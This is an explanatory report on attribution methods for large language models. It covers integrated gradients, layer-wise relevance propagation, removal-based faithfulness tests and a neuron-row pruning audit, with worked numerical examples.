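# Comparing integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, mean-activation scores and consensus rankings in large language models

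## What attribution scores are and how removal tests check them

Attribution methods score how much each part of a neural network, or of its input, contributed to a chosen output. In a large language model, the scored parts can be the tokens of a prompt (words and word pieces) or units inside the network. People use the scores to see which words a prediction depended on, to find the components responsible for a behaviour, and to choose components to delete so that the model is smaller (pruning).

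This report compares four scoring methods. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope of the output along a path from an "empty" reference input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's score backward through the network and divides it up at each layer. The mean-activation score is the average absolute size of a unit's output over sample text, and a consensus ranking averages the ranks from two other methods. These methods can produce different rankings for the same model, and nobody has a list of true contributions to compare them with. Researchers therefore check a ranking indirectly by removing the highest- or lowest-ranked parts and measuring how much the model's output changes.

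### From tokens to logits

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After the prompt "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how a transformer, the dominant design, computes these probabilities. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) taken from a table with one row per vocabulary entry. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector at each position is a running sum of the embedding and the block outputs so far.

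Attention moves information between positions. For position i, each attention head computes a weight a_ij for every position j up to and including i. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head also computes a value vector v_j from each of those positions, and its output is the weighted sum:

output at i = Σ a_ij · v_j, over all j ≤ i

What arrives from position j is thus a product. If the weight is close to zero, or the value is, almost nothing gets through.

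The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get a set of neuron activations, and then sums one output vector per neuron, each scaled by that neuron's activation. Most recent models use a gated version, which Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) write out neuron by neuron in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. In this version, each activation is the product of two numbers, one computed with a "gate" matrix and the nonlinear function, and the other with an "up" matrix. A third matrix, "down", maps the activations to a vector that is added to the running sum.

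After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one number, the logit z_w, for each vocabulary entry w. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities, p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v). An attribution method needs a single number to explain, and its user can choose the logit of "Paris", its probability, or the training loss. The choice matters because when a model is already nearly certain, the logit can change a good deal while the probability hardly changes.

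Most of the weights in these blocks sit in linear layers, which compute y = Wx + b. A *neuron row* is one row of the matrix W, which together with one entry of b produces one entry of y. The attention matrices (query, key, value and output) therefore have neuron rows too, although Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value that comes out of the nonlinear function in a feed-forward block. A gated neuron depends on two neuron rows, one in the gate matrix and one in the up matrix. Setting either row to zero makes the neuron's value zero, because that value is the product of one factor from each row.

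### One score per token, one score per row

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution as a vector with one signed entry for each input of a function f that returns a single number. A token does not fit this definition directly, because the network receives it as a vector. Gradient methods score each embedding dimension, so getting one score per token requires combining those scores.

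Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways. The first takes the gradient, meaning the slope of the output with respect to each number in the embedding, and computes the length (norm) of that list of slopes. The second multiplies each slope by the embedding's own value and adds up the products, which gives the score "input times gradient". *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two merging rules for scores u_1 to u_d that a method has already computed:

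mean: (u_1 + … + u_d) / d

L2 norm: √(u_1² + … + u_d²)

The mean and the L2 norm can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose token A scores 3 and −3 on two dimensions, and token B scores 1 and 1. The mean is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks first. The L2 norm is about 4.2 for A and 1.4 for B, so A ranks first. The orders differ because a norm discards the sign of each score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) make this point about images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adding that a sum over a pixel's colour channels keeps the sign and can show evidence against the predicted class. Two studies may therefore both report "IG" for the same prompt but list different top tokens, only because they merged the dimensions differently.

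A neuron row produces a single number at each position, so its scores need merging over texts but not over embedding dimensions. Token attribution is local, meaning that it concerns one prompt and one output. Someone who wants to prune a model needs scores that hold across many prompts, and gets them by averaging over sample text, called calibration data. Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference with pictures of bicycles. On average, the wheels and handlebar may distinguish a bicycle from other things, but if something hides them in a photograph, the classifier must have used other evidence, perhaps the cyclist. An average can therefore mislead about a single case, and a row that matters a great deal in a few rare contexts may get a low average score.

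### Faithfulness

A ranking is useful as an explanation only if it fits what the model does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. It calls an explanation plausible when it agrees with those marks and faithful when the model relied on the parts the explanation identifies. If a model reaches the expected answer in an unexpected way, a faithful explanation will look wrong to a person.

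The most direct check is to remove one input and record how far the output falls. A small function shows what this gives:

f = x1·x2 + min(x3, 1) + 0.05·x4

The function's value at (0.5, 6, 4, 10) is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. The first term is similar to attention, with x1 as the attention weight and x2 as the value it multiplies. Small changes in x3 don't affect the second term, because min(x3, 1) is 1 whenever x3 is above 1. The fourth input is the largest, but its coefficient is small. "Removing" an input means setting it to zero.

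| Input | Its value | f after zeroing it alone | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| x2 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| x3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| x4 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The falls add up to 7.5, but there is only 4.5 to explain, because the 3 that x1 and x2 produce together is counted twice, once for each input. Neither input contributes anything to that product without the other, which is also why Sarpong and Commey use x1·x2 alone as their running example. So even with four inputs and a known formula, removing one input at a time does not divide the credit cleanly. In a real model it also takes a lot of compute, because every removal requires another run of the network and a mid-sized model has more than a million neuron rows. Attribution methods need much less, so the usual practice is to compute the scores with one of them and then test the resulting ranking by removing whole sets at once.

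### Removing the top tokens, or everything else

DeYoung and colleagues supply the two formulas that most later work on text builds on. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on the full text x, and let R be the set of tokens that the explanation selects. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without R)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(R alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability drops to 0.30 without the top-scored tokens and to 0.85 with only those tokens. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. Better attributions have higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the top-scored tokens makes the model more confident.

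To apply the formulas to a list of scores, we must choose how many tokens count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues set this number to the average length of the passages that people marked in each dataset. They also average the formulas' results over cutoffs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

Testers must also choose how to remove a token. Deleting it shortens the text and moves its neighbours together. Jantsch and colleagues, who work with current language models, keep every position and set the embeddings of the chosen tokens to zero. They zero the top-K tokens in one test ("disruption") and all the others in a second ("recovery"), and measure the change in the probability of the correct next token. On long inputs, they zero tokens only within the supporting paragraph or the review and leave the rest of the prompt intact, so that there is no broken-off sentence just before the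 model must answer.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can contradict each other. If a model computes x1·x2 at the point (1, 1) and an explanation names only x1, removing x1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, the best possible comprehensiveness. Keeping only x1 also gives 0, the worst possible sufficiency. The opposite happens when a review has two sentences that are each enough to determine the prediction and an explanation names one of them. Sufficiency is excellent, but comprehensiveness is close to zero because the other sentence still supports the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for some model and input, the two measures rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They compare eight faithfulness measures in all. Most differ in whether they disturb the features that an explanation names or the remaining ones, and in whether they do so at one set size or several.

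### Removal in order of score

Samek and colleagues extended the test from a single removal to a sequence of removals, which produces a curve of outputs. The tester ranks the n units of an input from the highest score to the lowest. In *most-relevant-first* removal, the tester removes the units one at a time in that order and records the output after every step. *Least-relevant-first* removal uses the reverse order. If the ranking is good, the output should drop sharply early in most-relevant-first removal, but stay near its original value until close to the end in least-relevant-first removal.

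An area condenses a curve into one number. Write f_M(k) for the output after k steps of most-relevant-first removal, f_L(k) for the output after k steps of least-relevant-first removal, and L for the number of steps. Then:

area over the removal curve = 1/(L+1) · Σ [f(x) − f_M(k)], for k = 0 to L

area between the curves = 1/(L+1) · Σ [f_L(k) − f_M(k)], for k = 0 to L

Samek and colleagues average both over a set of images, and larger is better for both. The area depends on how much of the input the tester removes. In their comparison of methods, they replaced 100 small squares per image with random pixels, 15.7% of the picture, so the area describes only the very top of each ranking. DeYoung and colleagues apply the same idea to text and remove up to half the tokens. If one method is ahead at small removal fractions and another at large ones, their areas may be equal, which hides the fact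 that the better method depends on the fraction.

Least-relevant-first removal and the "keep only the top" test look like two experiments, but they are one. After k steps from the bottom, the units in places n−k+1 to n are gone and those in places 1 to n−k remain. That is exactly the input one gets by keeping the top n−k. It follows that

f(x) − f_L(k) = sufficiency of the top n−k units

with f as the model's score. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses this identity to define a test that inserts pixels into a blank picture, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes least-relevant-first removal in the same way, as keeping only the top features. The one condition is that both procedures fill the gaps with the same thing.

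Removing the lowest-ranked 100 of 1,000 tokens is the same as keeping the top 900, so the order within those 900 does not affect the result. A least-relevant-first test at 10% removal therefore checks only whether the bottom tenth of the list can be removed without changing the prediction, while at 90% it checks whether the top tenth alone is enough to preserve it. A method can do well at one fraction and poorly at the other.

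### An audit of neuron rows

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) apply this pair of removal orders to the inside of language models, using the same test for IG, LRP, mean activation and a consensus of rankings. They rank neuron rows, not tokens, so their results concern which parts of a network are expendable on average over sample text and do not directly identify which words of a prompt mattered.

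The audit covers seven scoring rules. Four of them, including mean activation, serve as comparisons and involve no attribution in the strict sense.

| Rule | Score of a row | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random number between 0 and 1 (three seeds) | nothing |
| Magnitude | mean absolute weight in the row | the weights only |
| Wanda, row version | sum over the row of absolute weight × typical size of the matching input | forward passes |
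| Mean activation | mean absolute output of the row over texts and positions | forward passes |
| LRP | relevance that reaches the row from the next-token loss, under the AttnLRP rules | one backward pass |
| IG | slope averaged over 16 points on a straight path from a zero reference | 16 backward passes |
| Consensus-2 | average of the row's LRP rank and its IG rank | both of the above |

Wanda is an established criterion for pruning individual weights. Eswar and colleagues had to sum it along each row to make it comparable, so its results in the audit can't be used to judge the original criterion.

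Eswar and colleagues ran the rules on five open-weight base models: Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B. The last part of each name gives the approximate number of parameters in billions. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 blocks of seven linear layers each, for a total of 224 layers and 1,376,256 rows. The number of rows per model ranges from about 377,000 to 3.5 million. All rows of a model go into a single ranking, so most of a rule's low-ranked rows can come from a few layers. The ranking leaves out the embedding table and the output head because each row there belongs to one vocabulary entry, and zeroing it would remove a token rather than a piece of shared computation.

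For every rule that needs data, the procedure computes scores on 128 samples from the training part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with at most 128 tokens per sample. It then sets the chosen rows and their bias entries to zero, from the bottom of the ranking in one run and from the top in another. It measures the damage without retraining, because further training can repair a badly pruned model and hide a poor ranking.

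The main outcome is perplexity on 256 samples from the test part of WikiText-2, each 512 tokens long. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p(the token that actually came next))

Lower perplexity is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, and one that is confidently wrong has a higher perplexity, with no upper limit. The tests measure perplexity at 19 removal fractions, from 0 to 90% in steps of 5 percentage points. Each step removes about 68,800 rows from LLaMA-3.1-8B. The tests also measure mean accuracy on eight standard tasks, including ARC's science questions and HellaSwag's commonsense completions, in steps of 10 percentage points. The models attempt all eight tasks without worked examples.

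The scoring samples and the test samples both come from WikiText-2, so the audit tests the rules that use data on text much like the text used to compute their scores. The eight tasks are a partial safeguard, and for LLaMA-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues also computed scores on C4, a collection of web pages.

To sum up a ranking at a given fraction they subtract one perplexity from the other:

validity gap = perplexity after most-relevant-first removal − perplexity after least-relevant-first removal

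A random ranking should give a gap near zero, and a good one a large positive gap. Eswar and colleagues argue that the general disruption from zeroing cancels out because both runs zero the same number of rows, though what such removals measure is disputed. Perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, so the larger perplexity dominates the gap, and the two are more informative when reported separately. Suppose two rankings both give a perplexity of 1,000,000 when the top rows are removed, but removing the bottom rows gives 100 for one and 10,000 for the other. The gaps are 999,900 and 990,000, almost the same, although the first ranking is far better at finding rows that the model can do without.

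The two runs also start to zero some of the same rows once the removal fraction passes 50%. At 90%, one run zeroes the top nine tenths of the list and the other zeroes the bottom nine tenths, so both zero the middle 80%. Any difference between the runs then comes from the 10% of rows that each one leaves intact.

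## The case for integrated gradients

The gradient is the attribution score that takes the least compute. A single backward pass, as used in training, gives the slope of the output with respect to every input. But the slope only describes how the output changes very close to the actual input, where the output may be flat. Integrated gradients was designed to address this problem.

### Where the gradient fails

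The earlier example, f = x1·x2 + min(x3, 1) + 0.05·x4, has slopes (6, 0.5, 0, 0.05) at (0.5, 6, 4, 10). Ranking by slope puts x1 far ahead of x2, although zeroing either one lowers the output by 3. Input times gradient fixes this by multiplying each slope by the input's value, which gives (3, 3, 0, 0.5). However, these scores add up to 6.5, while the function's value is 4.5. They also put x3 below x4, with a score of zero, although zeroing x3 lowers the output by twice as much as zeroing x4.

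The zero for x3 is due to saturation, because min(x3, 1) is flat at x3 = 4. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, uses the same case as its example. Its one-variable network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1). ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the slope at 2 is zero.

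Attention can saturate too. The slope of an attention weight a with respect to its own pre-softmax score is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.999. So when a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the gradient assigns very little credit to the tokens that determined where the head attends. The token at that position still gets credit through its value vector. Saturation in the final softmax does less harm to a ranking. With two candidate tokens, it multiplies every score by the same small number, which leaves the order unchanged.

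### Averaging the slope along a path

IG measures the slope at every point on a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x, and averages the results. For input i of a model F:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂F/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα, for α from 0 to 1

With an all-zero reference, the point at α in the example is (0.5α, 6α, 4α, 10α). The slope for x1 equals the value of x2, which is 6α. It averages 3 over the path, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 1.5. The slope for x2 averages 0.25, and multiplying by 6 also gives 1.5. The slope for x3 is 1 until 4α reaches 1, a quarter of the way along the path, and 0 after that. It averages 0.25, and multiplying by 4 gives 1. The slope for x4 is always 0.05, so its score is 0.5. The four scores (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5) add up to 4.5, the value of the function, and x3 now ranks above x4.

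For a real network nobody can solve the integral exactly, so software replaces it with a sum over m steps:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂F/∂x_i at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

| Steps | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 4.52 |
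| exact | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With one step and a zero reference, IG is the same as input times gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of its correct value, and they advise users to compare the sum with that value and add steps if they differ. Their highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps. The comparison can miss errors that cancel. In the example, the sum at 10 steps is only about 2% too high, but the score for x3 is 20% too low.

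### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for integrated gradients from axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. They chose this approach because they could not find an experiment that separates errors in the attribution method from bad behavior by the model or the effects of unnatural inputs.

*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). IG satisfies it by the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, the output changes at the rate Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output, and each term of the sum integrates to one IG score.

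*Sensitivity* requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. This follows from completeness, since every other feature has x_i − x′_i = 0 and scores zero. The plain gradient violates sensitivity in the min(x, 1) example.

*Implementation invariance* requires the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with two small networks:

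ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both networks give the same output for every input, including an output of 1 at (3, 1). With a zero reference, IG gives x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of −0.5 in both networks, because it uses only the slopes of the overall function. LRP gives the two networks different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and an explanation of the function should not depend on which weights training produced.

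Methods that use curved paths also satisfy these axioms, so Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry condition. If swapping two features never changes the function's output, and both have equal values in the input and in the reference, they must get equal scores. Among methods that use a single path, only IG's straight line always meets this condition. Later work found counterexamples to some of the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four different sets of axioms, each of which only IG satisfies within a class of attribution methods.

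### From embeddings to internal units

In a language model, the inputs on the path are the embedding values. A prompt of n tokens with d dimensions each has n·d values, which all move together from the reference to their actual values. Adding up each token's d scores gives token scores that still sum to F(x) − F(x′). Taking the L2 norm of the d scores instead loses this property.

Sundararajan and colleagues showed early on that IG scores can expose a model's mistakes. They applied IG to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. They found that the network used sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry model, several atoms with different neighbours got identical scores, which led the researchers to an error in the architecture. It had not fully combined the features of atoms with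 those of atom pairs.

The same formula works inside a network, because the activations of one layer are the inputs to everything after it. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses IG to choose neurons for pruning. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a further reason to use a straight path here. A hidden layer's activations form a vector, and the axes we use to describe it are often arbitrary. If we rotate the axes so that one points along the vector, all the activity lies on that axis, so it should get all the credit. Apollo Research sketches a proof that, among path methods and their averages, only the straight path always gives this result.

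*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that compares two prompts. It moves the model's input in a straight line from one prompt to the other, averages the slope of the output with respect to an internal unit, and multiplies this average by the difference in the unit's activation between the two prompts. The unit's activation may not change in a straight line even though the input does, so the scores may not add up to the change in output. The two approaches are both called IG but can rank the same units differently.

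### What it costs

Each step of IG needs a forward pass and a backward pass, so the 16-step IG in Eswar and colleagues' audit of neuron rows takes about 16 times as much compute as a single gradient or one run of LRP. The audit does not include input times gradient, so it cannot show how much the 15 extra steps improve the ranking.

Sixteen passes are still far fewer than the million or more needed to remove rows one at a time. A commenter on the Apollo Research post asked whether IG is simply slower than removal. The reply said that it is slower for a single connection between two units, but not for all the connections between two layers. With d units in each layer, removal takes d² forward passes, while IG takes d times the number of steps. For d = 4,096 and 16 steps, removal takes about 16.8 million passes and IG takes 65,536.

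Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because a backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations, applies IG only to models with fewer than 7 billion parameters because of memory constraints. Eswar and colleagues ran IG on models of up to 12 billion parameters with one 80-gigabyte graphics card, using texts of at most 128 tokens. Scores averaged over many texts can take less computation. Expected Gradients, which Arora and colleagues include in their comparisons, takes the slope at one random point on the path instead of at m fixed points, and gives the same result on average.

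### Evidence from language models

In in-context learning, a model applies the pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt to a new case. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2025 workshop) reported that IG scores reliably capture how much individual examples influence a prediction. Later examples generally got higher scores, and methods that do not use gradients had found the same bias. This agreement is some evidence that the bias comes from the models rather than from IG. It is weaker evidence that IG is accurate on single prompts, because a method could reproduce the average preference for later examples and still often pick out the wrong example.

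In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) built artificial tasks in which most examples fit more than one rule and a single example settles which rule is right. They then tested whether attribution methods identify that example. In a toy version, "2 → 4" fits both "add two" and "double", but "5 → 10" fits only "double". They compared IG with three other methods and found that a simple method worked best. Gradient-based methods also generally had more trouble with larger models, which weakens the case for IG in the models people most want to explain.

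Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, report another poor result for IG. They joined a passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question, and computed token scores for the first token of the model's answer. Their measure is the share of the score on the marked evidence in the science passage minus the share on the story. For IG it was negative on all four models, from −0.28 on LLaMA to −0.41 on Phi-3, so IG assigned a larger share to the irrelevant story than to the evidence. The story comes first, so a preference for late text cannot explain this.

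The size of these numbers is hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues normalise the scores to sum to one. Their own method never produces negative scores, so its result on this measure should not exceed 1, yet it reaches 5.10. The signs of the results and the order of the methods are more informative than the distances between them. The test also measures agreement with passages that two other language models marked as evidence, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

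### Choosing the reference input

IG explains the difference between two outputs, so its scores depend on what the user compares the prompt with. In the example, suppose the reference keeps x1 at 0.5 and sets the other three inputs to zero. Then x1 never changes along the path, so its score drops to 0 and x2 gets all 3 points of their product. The new scores, (0, 3, 1, 0.5), also add up to 4.5, so both sets are complete.

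Several inputs can serve as the reference for a language model. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zero embeddings, the padding token that fills up short texts, the mask token that some models use for hidden words, and averages. The reference can also be another prompt. If we compare "The capital of France is" with "The capital of Italy is", the tokens that both prompts share do not change along the path, so they score zero and "France" receives the entire attribution. With a zero reference, "capital" can also score. The Italy prompt helps explain why the model predicts "Paris" for France and not for Italy, while the zero reference explains what the whole prompt adds to the logit of "Paris".

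Sundararajan and colleagues say that a good reference should contain no signal and that the model's output on it should be near zero. A near-zero output is not enough because a slightly altered picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", and using it as the reference would mix its own features into the explanation. For text, they recommend the zero embedding. It matches no real token, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero is the natural limit for an unimportant word.

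Choosing a reference is even harder inside a network. If each layer's reference is its average activation, that average generally differs from what the layer would compute from the previous layer's average, so the scores for one layer do not add up to the activations in the next. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose. IG's supporters can fairly reply that every attribution method depends on such assumptions, as Sarpong and Commey argue, and that IG at least makes its reference explicit, but this does not make two IG rankings with different references comparable.

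### Paths that pass through no real text

A point halfway between zero and the embedding of "France" is not the embedding of any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021) object in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that a model's gradients at such points may reveal little about how it treats text. They therefore bend the path so that it passes close to the embeddings of actual words. They report better results than standard IG on several sentiment datasets, in both automatic tests and human ratings.

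*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) changes one token at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. It reports significantly better results than both standard IG and the method of Sanyal and Ren, mostly for models like BERT that read text in both directions. It also recommends using the mask token instead of padding as the reference.

Moving one token at a time stays close to real text but loses IG's main attraction, completeness across the whole input. Completeness now applies to each token separately, so a token's dimension scores sum to the fall in output when the mask replaces that token. A user could get this sum from two forward passes without computing any gradients. In the example with a zero reference, the scores become (3, 3, 1, 0.5), exactly the falls from removing one input at a time, and the product x1·x2 again counts twice.

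Normalisation layers cause a separate problem for paths that start at zero. Most transformers rescale the vector at each position to a standard size before each block. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by √(r² + ε), where r is the root mean square of its entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For an embedding scaled down to α times its full length, the size after rescaling, as a fraction of the standard size, is

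s(α) = α / √(α² + ε/r²)

where r now refers to the full embedding. If ε/r² is 0.0001, then s is already 0.99 at α = 1/16. The first attention block therefore receives almost the same vectors at that point as at the end of the path. Nearly all of the rise in s from 0 to 1 happens before the first of 16 evenly spaced points, and the 16-step sum recovers only 0.03 of it. Even 1,000 steps recover only 0.95.

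The effect is less extreme in a complete model, because the running sum also carries the raw embedding past the blocks, and the embedding's share of that sum keeps growing along the path. How much the rescaling matters depends on ε and on the size of the embeddings. Checking that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) will usually reveal the error, and this check matters more with 16 steps than with 300. Placing more of the points near zero helps, as does using a reference such as the mask token, whose embedding has a normal length. Rescaling also weakens the argument that short embeddings mark unimportant words, since the blocks respond mostly to an embedding's direction rather than its length.

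### Whether completeness is worth requiring

In the LessWrong discussion of the Apollo Research post, one commenter saw no reason to care about the slope at the reference input and doubted that completeness is worth wanting. In their view, there is no sensible way to divide an output into parts that add up. Someone replied that completeness helps keep scores properly normalised, since unbounded numbers hardly seem to be attributions, but said they were not very confident.

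The sceptic has the better case on rankings, because completeness fixes the total of the scores but not their order. In the example, the scores (0, 0, 0, 4.5) would also be complete. Researchers may also give up completeness when they average over many texts to rank internal units. Apollo Research takes the root mean square of a unit's scores, so that positive and negative ones do not cancel, and notes that the result is no longer complete.

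The axioms also do not prevent serious errors in a removal test. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero reference. Along the path, x1 is always the smaller input, so IG gives it the full score of 1 and gives x2 zero. But setting either input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value, which averages each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can change from their reference values, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but in a removal test it is wrong to rank x2 as expendable.

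Arora and colleagues cite a more general result by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024): a method that is both complete and linear, as IG is, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model's output responds to changes near an input. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of its scores for each model. This failure does not necessarily happen in every model, so experiments are still needed to determine how useful IG is in language models.

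Arora and colleagues instead propose training the ranking itself. Their method repeatedly picks a number of units to keep, replaces the activations of the rest with those from another prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. They prove that a single step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, the IG scores up to a constant shift, with each part of the path weighted by how often training picks the corresponding number of units. When every number is equally likely, the result is ordinary IG. IG is then a first approximation to a ranking that works across all removal fractions, which may not be the best ranking for any particular fraction.

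## The case for layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP needs only one backward pass, while IG has to run the network many times because it averages gradients along a path. LRP starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, using values already computed in the forward pass. Bach and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in 2015. Their rules did not cover attention, and the variants for transformers differ mainly in how they handle it. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues derived the rules that Eswar and colleagues later used to rank neuron rows.

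### Conservation and the epsilon rule

The user picks an output, such as the logit of "Paris", and treats its value as the total relevance to distribute. R_j is the relevance of unit j in one layer, and R_i←j is the part of it that goes to unit i in the layer below. *Conservation* requires these parts to add up to R_j. The relevance of each lower unit is the sum of the parts it receives from all the units above it, R_i = Σ_j R_i←j, so every layer has the same total. Like completeness in IG, conservation fixes the total but not how it is divided.

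For a linear layer z_j = Σ_i W_ji·x_i + b_j, the *epsilon rule* divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the sum:

R_i = Σ_j R_j · W_ji·x_i / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))

If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to an output of 4, and the output has relevance 2, the inputs receive relevance scores of 3 and −1. The negative score marks an input that pulled the output down. The small constant ε matters when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.999 and no ε, the same relevance of 2 would be split into 12,000 and −11,998.

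The bias b_j also receives a share of the relevance, which the method does not propagate any further. Achtibat and colleagues follow Bach and colleagues in treating the bias as an extra input with a fixed value of one, so they count its relevance as conserved. The token scores can still add up to less than the logit, because they leave out the bias's share.

### Backward through a transformer block

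AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule for all the linear layers of a language model. It also applies the rule to the running sum, dividing the relevance between a block's output and its input vector in proportion to their values.

An activation function has one input and one output, so layer-wise relevance propagation passes all of the output's relevance back to the input. This *identity rule* handles saturation. In the earlier example, f = x1·x2 + min(x3, 1) + 0.05·x4 at (0.5, 6, 4, 10), the second term contributes 1, and the rule assigns all of it to x3, even though the gradient with respect to x3 is zero.

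Normalisation layers are harder because making their input vector 1% longer barely changes their output. If we multiply each input by its slope and add up the products, we therefore get almost zero, and the relevance disappears. Ali and colleagues showed in 2022 that more than 99% of it is lost at typical settings. They fixed this by treating the divisor, which is the vector's own size, as a constant, and AttnLRP does the same. LRP is then unaffected by the insensitivity to length that forces IG to take many steps near a zero reference. However, no unit gets credit for its effect on the divisor, even though one very large entry can shrink all the others.

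In attention, dimension p of the output at position i is o_ip = Σ_j a_ij·v_jp. AttnLRP first divides the relevance of o_ip among the products in this sum, and then gives half of each part to the weight and half to the value. Leaving out ε, the weight receives

relevance of a_ij = Σ_p R_ip · a_ij·v_jp / (2·o_ip)

Achtibat and colleagues justify splitting relevance equally between two multiplied factors with the Shapley value, which gives both factors equal credit when the reference is zero. Applying the epsilon rule to each factor separately would count the relevance twice. AttnLRP also splits relevance equally between queries and keys, whose products give the attention scores before the softmax, and between the "gate" and "up" factors in a gated feed-forward block.

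CP-LRP, the variant of Ali and colleagues (the letters stand for "conservative propagation"), treats the attention weights as constants. All of the relevance goes to the values, and none reaches the queries or keys. In the example, x1 has the role of the attention weight:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| CP-LRP | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
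| IG, zero reference | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The CP-LRP scores match the IG scores when the IG reference keeps x1 at its actual value. CP-LRP explains which information the model used, taking the attention weights as given, while AttnLRP also tries to explain the attention weights themselves.

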